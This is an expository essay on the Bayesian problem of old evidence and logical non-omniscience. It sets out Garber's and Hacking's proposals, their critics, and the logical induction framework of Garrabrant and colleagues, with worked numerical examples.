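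Good's rule allows too many different revisions. Suppose the probability of h is 0.4 and that of "h and e" is 0.3. When a person learns that h implies e, the two must become equal, but the person could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The rule also requires people to learn logic differently from facts, which Garber finds hard to justify. It fails worst in the case of Mercury, where e is already certain. The probability of e given h is then already 1, so the rule requires no change.

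Conditionalization always gives a definite result, but it requires that "h entails e" begin with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Garber allows for this by limiting the theory to the problem at hand. He compares it to a pocket calculator into which a scientist enters only the relevant sentences, whereas some Bayesians have hoped to build something like a scientific robot, with a language that can express every hypothesis and all of mathematics. In the case of Mercury, the relevant sentences are h, e and "h entails e". The calculator treats each as a unit without internal structure, and any assignment of true or false to these units counts as a possible state of the world. Coherence then requires certainty only of sentences whose truth follows from how "and", "or" and "not" combine the units, such as "e or not e", so it imposes no particular probability on "h entails e".

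That would leave "entails" without any meaning, so Garber adds a condition called (K*):

P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e").

In other words, the person gives probability 0 to h being true and entailing e while e is false. Garber proves that this condition does not bring back logical omniscience, even for a language with infinitely many basic sentences. The person can be uncertain of every entailment sentence except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction, which must have probability 0.

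Garber then works an example in which e is certain, while h and "h entails e" each have probability 0.4:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the person learns that h entails e, they keep only the first column of figures, so the new probability of h is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. If they had learned that h does not entail e, the probability of h would have fallen to 0.1 divided by 0.6, or about 0.17.

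The rise depends on the figures inside the table, not just on the totals. If the top left figure were 0.16, with the others adjusted to keep the same totals, the probability of h would stay at 0.4. If it were 0.1, the probability would fall to 0.25. Confidence in h rises exactly when the person thinks the entailment is more likely if h is true than if h is false. In Garber's table these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. Garber proves that for any intermediate totals, h becomes more probable on infinitely many tables, so old evidence can support a new theory. But Garber admits to having found no illuminating description of when it should.

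### Garber and Hacking

Garber rejects making coherence depend on what a person knows about logic, because this would provide little of the mathematical structure that Bayesians want and would bring the disputed notion of knowledge into the foundations of the theory. In a note, he names Hacking's paper and Good's 1950 book as examples of the idea he is rejecting. Yet he calls his own solution "very much in the spirit of Hacking's" in one note, and says in another that conditionalizing on an entailment is consistent with Hacking's approach.

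The example of the three horses shows that the complaint about structure is fair to Hacking's axioms. It is less fair to Pettigrew's version, which uses possible worlds to recover the structure and does not rely on the notion of knowledge. Garber also does not entirely avoid the question of what a person has understood, since (K*) assumes that the person understands what "entails" means.

In Pettigrew's example, someone has the sentence "h entails e" in their language but does not yet see how it relates to h and e. Once they do, they rule out every world in which h and "h entails e" are true but e is false. None of these three sentences states what they have learned, so they have nothing to conditionalize on. Under superconditioning, Pettigrew's rule for such cases, they first write their old probabilities as a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds they previously considered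 possible. They then delete the worlds they have ruled out and scale up the remaining weights to sum to 1.

The rule also completes the earlier example, in which A, B and "A or B" had probabilities of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. When the person learns that A and B are not both true, they delete the world in which both are true, which has a weight of 2/12. The weights of the other three worlds become 1/10 (only A is true), 6/10 (only B is true) and 3/10 (neither is true), so the new probabilities are 1/10 for A, 3/5 for B and 7/10 for "A or B". In other cases the old probabilities can be written as an average in several ways, and the rule then permits more than one result.

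### Eells's criticisms

Eells thinks Hacking asks too little of people. Hacking's bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, so if the bettor hasn't noticed that their betting rates are inconsistent, neither has the bookmaker. The theory then requires only that people not be knowingly incoherent, and each person sets their own standard for how simple a logical fact must be before they have to see it.

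This is a good objection to Hacking's definition of coherence, but not to his axioms. The axioms require the person with the shuffled cards to be certain of the last line of a proof even if they have not sorted the cards. A bookmaker with the same unsorted cards could fail to see a sure win. If so, someone can meet the definition without satisfying the axioms, although Hacking stated that the same people satisfy both.

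Eells objects that Garber's theory requires too much logical knowledge in some cases and too little in others. To be coherent in Garber's sense, a person must be certain of every tautology of the chosen language, including some that no human being could recognise. But they need not be certain that everything red is red, if the language treats that sentence as a single unit. A richer language would only change which logical truths they must be certain of. Eells also imagines two sentences in the language that have the same complicated logical form as a theory and its evidence. The person must see that one of these sentences implies the other, but may miss the identical connection between the theory and the evidence.

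Garber could reply that a pocket calculator with three basic sentences has only eight combinations of truth values, so checking its tautologies takes little work. The reply is weaker for the infinite language in the proofs. Eells proposes that the complexity of a logical fact should decide whether a rational person has to recognise it, but offers no measure of complexity. Pettigrew weighs how hard the reasoning would be for a particular person against how much depends on it. This partly replaces a measure of complexity, and it doesn't require ranking all logical truths by difficulty.

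### When should an entailment raise confidence?

Eells also points out that Garber shows only that discovering an entailment can support a theory, not that it should have done so in Einstein's case. Jeffrey tries to supply the missing argument in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983). In his reconstruction, Newton expected his theory of gravitation to imply the truth about the tides before he knew in detail what that truth was. Jeffrey proves that discovering such an implication must raise a person's confidence in a theory if two conditions hold: the person was not already sure that the theory implies nothing false about the tides, and learning merely that it implies something about them, true or false, would not have lowered the person's confidence in it.

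A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.3, there is a 0.6 chance that it implies something about the tides, and learning that it does would leave its probability at 0.3. The probability that the theory is true and implies something about the tides is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. Since a true theory has no false consequences, 0.18 is also the probability that the theory is true and implies the truth about the tides. If the chance that the theory implies the truth about the tides is 0.4, its probability given that discovery is 0.18 divided by 0.4, or 0.45.

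Some restriction is necessary. Jeffrey gives the example of a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light. This would count against the theory, because a theory of acupuncture with that implication probably implies everything, and any theory that implies everything is inconsistent.

Eells finds Jeffrey's second condition too restrictive. Suppose a person gives h a probability of 0.6 and thinks it equally likely that h entails the known fact e and that h entails not-e. Since e is true, h is false if it entails not-e. On learning only that h entails one or the other, the person cannot give h more than 0.5, so the condition fails. Yet discovering that h entails e could still be impressive. If h would have a probability of 0.9 given that discovery, its probability would fall to 0.45 when the person learned that h entails either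 e or not-e, and rise to 0.9 when the person learned that it entails e. Eells concludes that no single condition will cover all the cases in which an entailment supports a theory. Whether it does depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on what else the person believes, so philosophers should study historical cases one at a time.

Glymour had heard Garber's solution before publishing the problem, and agreed that what matters is the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence. But he doubted that probabilities add anything of interest, and thought that philosophers should study the connection itself. On Glymour's own account, data support a hypothesis if an instance of it can be calculated from them, and the calculation may use other parts of a theory. Garber answers that such connections are too easy to find. With a contrived extra assumption, an instance of an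 equation in physics could be calculated from the figures in a sociological survey. Probabilities help explain why scientists ignore that connection and take others seriously.

Later proposals have sought more general conditions. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger 2014) combines Garber's idea with the counterfactual one. Scientists learn that the theory accounts for the evidence, and Sprenger judges the effect on the theory by the probabilities they might have had if they were not already certain of the evidence. This avoids giving e a probability of 1, but it seems to address hypothetical confidence rather than actual confidence. Einstein's confidence in his theory rose when he did his calculation, though he was already certain of Mercury's motion.

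*A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson 2015) relaxes some of the usual assumptions of Garber-style solutions. Its approach and Sprenger's both apply when a theory explains a fact without entailing it, for instance by making it likely. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that both solutions are either unsound or under-motivated. Eells's doubts about Jeffrey suggest why this is hard to avoid, since a condition strong enough to guarantee a rise in confidence may need as much defence as the rise itself.

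Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, argue instead that a theory gains support when scientists become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they already know. This would deal with the acupuncture example. Einstein's theory already explains the effect of gravity on light, so nobody would come to think that only acupuncture could.

*Fragmentation and old evidence* (2021) proposes a solution in which a person's beliefs fall into separate fragments that are not all in use at once. This resembles Hacking's observation that someone can know two things without having put them together. But if each fragment has its own probabilities, the person no longer has the single set of betting rates that Hacking's axioms and Garber's (K*) apply to.

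## Logical induction: probabilities before there is a proof

Hacking's axioms determine which probabilities a person may hold before finding a proof, but not which of them are reasonable. The gambler who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π may give 7 a probability of 10%. The axioms also allow the gambler to give it 99% for no reason and divide the remaining 1% among the other nine digits. A theory of logical uncertainty should explain what is wrong with the second choice.

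### Sampling a number without knowing which number it is

One partial answer builds on the Monte Carlo estimate of π, in which the share of random points that land inside the circle should be close to π/4. Suppose an assistant, whom I. J. Good called the Statistician's Stooge, scatters the points and tells a statistician only how many fell inside a certain region, without describing it. The statistician starts with probability spread evenly over all possible shares from 0 to 1, then conditionalizes on the count.

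In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane list this device among the existing replies to Savage. In an example they worked through in 2012, a statistician who obeys all the standard axioms becomes more than 99.9% confident that the sixth decimal of π is 2, which is correct.

The method works only if the statistician does not know what the assistant is sampling. A coherent person who knows that the share is exactly π/4 must already be certain of every digit, so the count cannot change their probabilities. The statistician therefore has to give up the principle that people should use all their evidence. Sampling is also infeasible for remote digits. The sixth decimal takes hundreds of trillions of points, and each further decimal takes about a hundred times as many. For the 87,653rd, the number of points would have more than 175,000 digits.

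Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane propose instead to accept that people are incoherent about mathematics and to measure how incoherent they are. Their 1999 measure compares how much a bookmaker is sure to win with the size of the bets. In a simple version, if the digit is not a 7, a betting rate of 0.1 guarantees a loss of 10 cents on a ticket that pays $1, and a rate of 0.99 guarantees a loss of 99 cents. If the digit is a 7, the losses are 90 cents and 1 cent. For a single digit, then, the gambler can't tell which rate is less incoherent without knowing whether the digit is a 7.

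### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues ask how a reasoner could learn from the mathematical questions it has already settled. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI wanted such a theory because AI systems may have to reason about computer programs, including themselves, and because their designers could check practical methods against an ideal one.

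The theory represents the reasoner as a market. Each day, a computer program sets a price between $0 and $1 on a ticket for every sentence of a formal language. A ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. The reasoner must buy and sell at these prices, so they serve as its betting rates.

The reasoner learns from a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of sentences. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

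A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and the list gradually rules worlds out. A world remains open on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every published sentence true. An open world may still contain mistakes about arithmetic that the list has not yet ruled out. As in Garber's pocket calculator, a sentence that begins "for every number" counts as a single unit, so a world can make it true and one of its instances false until the list rules this out.

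A trader is a program that buys and sells tickets, and its orders can depend on all the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that it runs in polynomial time. The time it takes to produce its strategy for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

A trader's total in an open world is its cash plus the value of its tickets in that world. The trader exploits the market if its totals can rise without limit but never fall below some fixed amount, on any day in any world then open. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader's worst total is a loss of $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 every ticket is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day and its total rises without limit.

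A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

This scoring method avoids the distortion in Hacking's bets, which are settled only when the two sides learn the answer. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither prove nor refute A or B separately. A trader pays $5 for ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each. Once "A or B" is on the list, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every open world, although nobody will ever learn which sentence is true. Under Hacking's arrangement the trader would only get the $5 back. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts the theory with a market that pays out whenever someone proves a sentence. Prices in that market would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable. Garrabrant's theory uses worlds instead, so it can give unprovable sentences a probability above zero and still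 make the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.

### Buying the cheaper of two equivalent sentences

A simple trader compares the prices of a sentence φ and its double negation, "not-not-φ". It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 60 cents, the difference is 0.2, so the trader buys 0.2 of a ticket on φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 of a ticket on not-not-φ for 12 cents.

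| | If φ is true | If φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the two trades | +4 cents | +4 cents |
| Trader collects on φ | +20 cents | 0 |
| Trader pays out on not-not-φ | −20 cents | 0 |
| Total | +4 cents | +4 cents |

The gain in dollars is the square of the difference, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the difference stayed at 20 cents, the trader would make 4 cents a day without risk, and so would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the squares of the daily differences must therefore have a finite sum. This allows the market to misprice the two sentences for a while, but forces the differences to shrink towards zero.

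This trader does not need to have an opinion about φ or know what φ means. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, makes the general point that if an efficient method can identify a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to exploit the market.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

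Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce a logical inductor for any deductive process. A program can list the infinitely many efficient traders, and the algorithm adds one more each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget in an open world. It then combines all the orders, giving less weight to later traders and to copies with larger budgets.

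The weights ensure that the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it includes a small share in a copy of that trader with a large enough budget, and its other parts can lose at most $2 in total. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the combined trader from exploiting the market.

It does so by looking for prices at which this opponent cannot profit. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy, up to a maximum of $1, and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, down to zero. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only tickets that already cost $1 and sells only tickets that already cost nothing, so it gains nothing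 in any world. A computer can try one list of fractions after another until it comes close enough to these prices to keep the gain on day n below 1/2ⁿ dollars, or at most $1 over all days together.

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous adjustments, so the theory requires traders' strategies to be continuous, meaning that a trader's orders may not jump when prices change by a tiny amount. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at any other price, when it is false. The trader would always profit, and no price would stop it from trading. A continuous trader has to reduce its purchases gradually before it starts selling, so at some price in between it does neither. The trader in φ and not-not-φ meets the requirement because its orders shrink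 along with the difference in price.

### What a logical inductor learns

In a logical inductor, the price of each sentence approaches a fixed value. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These fixed values are coherent. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the axioms leave undecided. But coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. The market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012, so the more distinctive results concern how prices improve before proofs are found.

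Suppose an efficient program can write out an endless series of theorems. Then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof appears much later. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove that it always does. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program on input n would prove this sentence, but might take until long after day n. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy tickets and profit when the proofs arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verifies enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting new ones.

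This result covers infinite sequences of statements, not individual theorems. One of the paper's opening examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with a good deal of evidence behind it in 2016. The theory does not determine how confident anyone should have been in the hypothesis, given that evidence.

The market's prices also come to reflect how sentences are related before they reflect which ones are true. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on input n must add up to nearly 1 by day n, once n is large enough. Similarly, if an efficient program kept producing lists like Smithies's, with fifty theorems and fifty refutable formulas, the hundred prices on each list would come to add up to nearly 50.

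A logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to a late digit of π being a 7 if the digit is too hard to predict in time. The detailed example in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper uses positions in π given by the Ackermann function, which grow much faster than n and soon become far too large for anyone to calculate the digits in time. Their summary gives the same 10% for "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large, provided that late digits are hard to predict. But known methods calculate the nth digit in polynomial time, so a trader that has until day n can predict it, and the price would have to approach 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 when it is not.

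For these positions, the theorem assumes that the sentences look random to efficient traders, meaning that a tenth of them are true in the long run, both overall and in any infinite selection that an efficient strategy can pick out, even using the market's prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents. If it kept returning to 8 cents, a trader could buy on those days and gain 2 cents per ticket on average, since about one ticket in ten would pay $1. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the digits of π behave this way. The price of any one sentence still moves to $0 or $1 after the deductive process settles it.

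A reasoner with sensible probabilities can still have a poor record. Suppose one sentence states that a certain unpredictable digit is even, the next ten all state this of a second digit, the next hundred of a third, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence in advance. Yet if the digit that a billion sentences describe turns out to be even, the reasoner will have given 50% to a billion true sentences. The paper's calibration theorem is therefore conditional. Among sentences that the market prices at about 80 cents, the share of truths converges to 80% if it converges at all.

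### Hacking's bookmaker and the efficient trader

Both theories weaken the Dutch book test by restricting the opponent. Hacking's bookmaker may know no more than the bettor. In logical induction, an efficient trader may use knowledge that the market's prices do not yet reflect, but it has limited computing time. Logical induction thus meets Eells's complaint that Hacking forbids incoherence only when the reasoner knows about it. A reasoner fails the test if a fast program could find a pattern the reasoner missed and profit from it without limit.

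In the short run, however, Hacking's axioms are stricter. Given what Kelly knows about the bear cub, they require her to assign zero probability to being safe now. A logical inductor could miss such connections for a million days before learning to make them.

The gambler who gives 7 a probability of 99% also escapes criticism, because a mistake about one digit can lose only a limited amount. The criterion rules out giving 99% to 7 for every digit in an endless series of unpredictable digits. It therefore supports 10% as a policy for such a series, but not as a judgement about the 87,653rd digit.

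Garrabrant and colleagues call their approach "quite similar" to Hacking's in spirit but call his methods "ultimately unsatisfactory". They object that relaxing the axioms until someone proves an implication leaves open what probabilities to hold before the proof. Their own theory answers that question only in the long run.

### What the theory cannot do

No algorithm can calculate how long every theorem's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. Someone could then search for a proof while checking the sentence's later prices against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would find a proof. If not, the price would approach a value below $1 and eventually fall outside one of the margins. This would decide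 whether any sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no algorithm can do.

The proofs also suggest that learning can be very slow. The trader that corrects the prices of digits limits its losses by never holding more than one undecided ticket in total. After a purchase, it may have to wait for the answer before it can bet again, and answers about Ackermann positions take an extremely long time to arrive.

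Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out. Its basic idea of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is nevertheless common in machine learning. The algorithm also does not solve Savage's problem of how to account for the effort of thinking. It cannot direct its computation toward a digit that someone has to bet on, or determine whether a further calculation is worth the effort.

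*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, comes closer to these practical questions. It considers agents that face one decision after another, including bets on digits of π. Such an agent must keep testing every efficient strategy that is predicted to earn high rewards, and follow those whose rewards match the prediction. This is a standard for making choices, but it again applies only over an endless series of decisions.

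*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) instead describes a mathematician who works on particular conjectures and has a degree of confidence in each statement in a network linked by implication. Proving a consequence of a conjecture raises the mathematician's confidence in it. A calculation can therefore be informative because it reduces uncertainty about the conjecture, even though its result was never a matter of chance. The network already contains the logical links, whereas a logical inductor has to learn them from the deductive process.

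Some desirable properties are beyond any computable method. It seems reasonable to grow more confident that all numbers have a property as one checks more of them without finding an exception. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied reasoners whose confidence approaches certainty in this way whenever the general claim is true and calculation can check each case. Their theorem, presented in MIRI's *New report* (2014), is that if such a reasoner's probabilities are computable and meet some plausible coherence conditions, they will approach arbitrarily low values for some short true statements of the more complex form "for every number there is another number such that...".

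Logical inductors avoid this result because they do not always approach certainty about true generalisations. One example is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. For each n, the axioms can prove that no proof of n characters ends in a contradiction, and a logical inductor learns to price each of these statements near $1 as it comes up. But Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove the general claim if they are consistent, so the price of that claim approaches a value below $1.

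Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a related requirement, the Gaifman condition. Under this condition, the probability that every number has a property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Someone who meets the condition and is certain of every correct calculation must also be certain of every truth of arithmetic, however complex. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The most natural weaker system that Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel find replaces truth with provability. A formula can define the resulting probabilities, but no computer can calculate them. The same restriction applies to logical inductors, since a computer can calculate the prices for any given day but not, in general,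 the values they approach.
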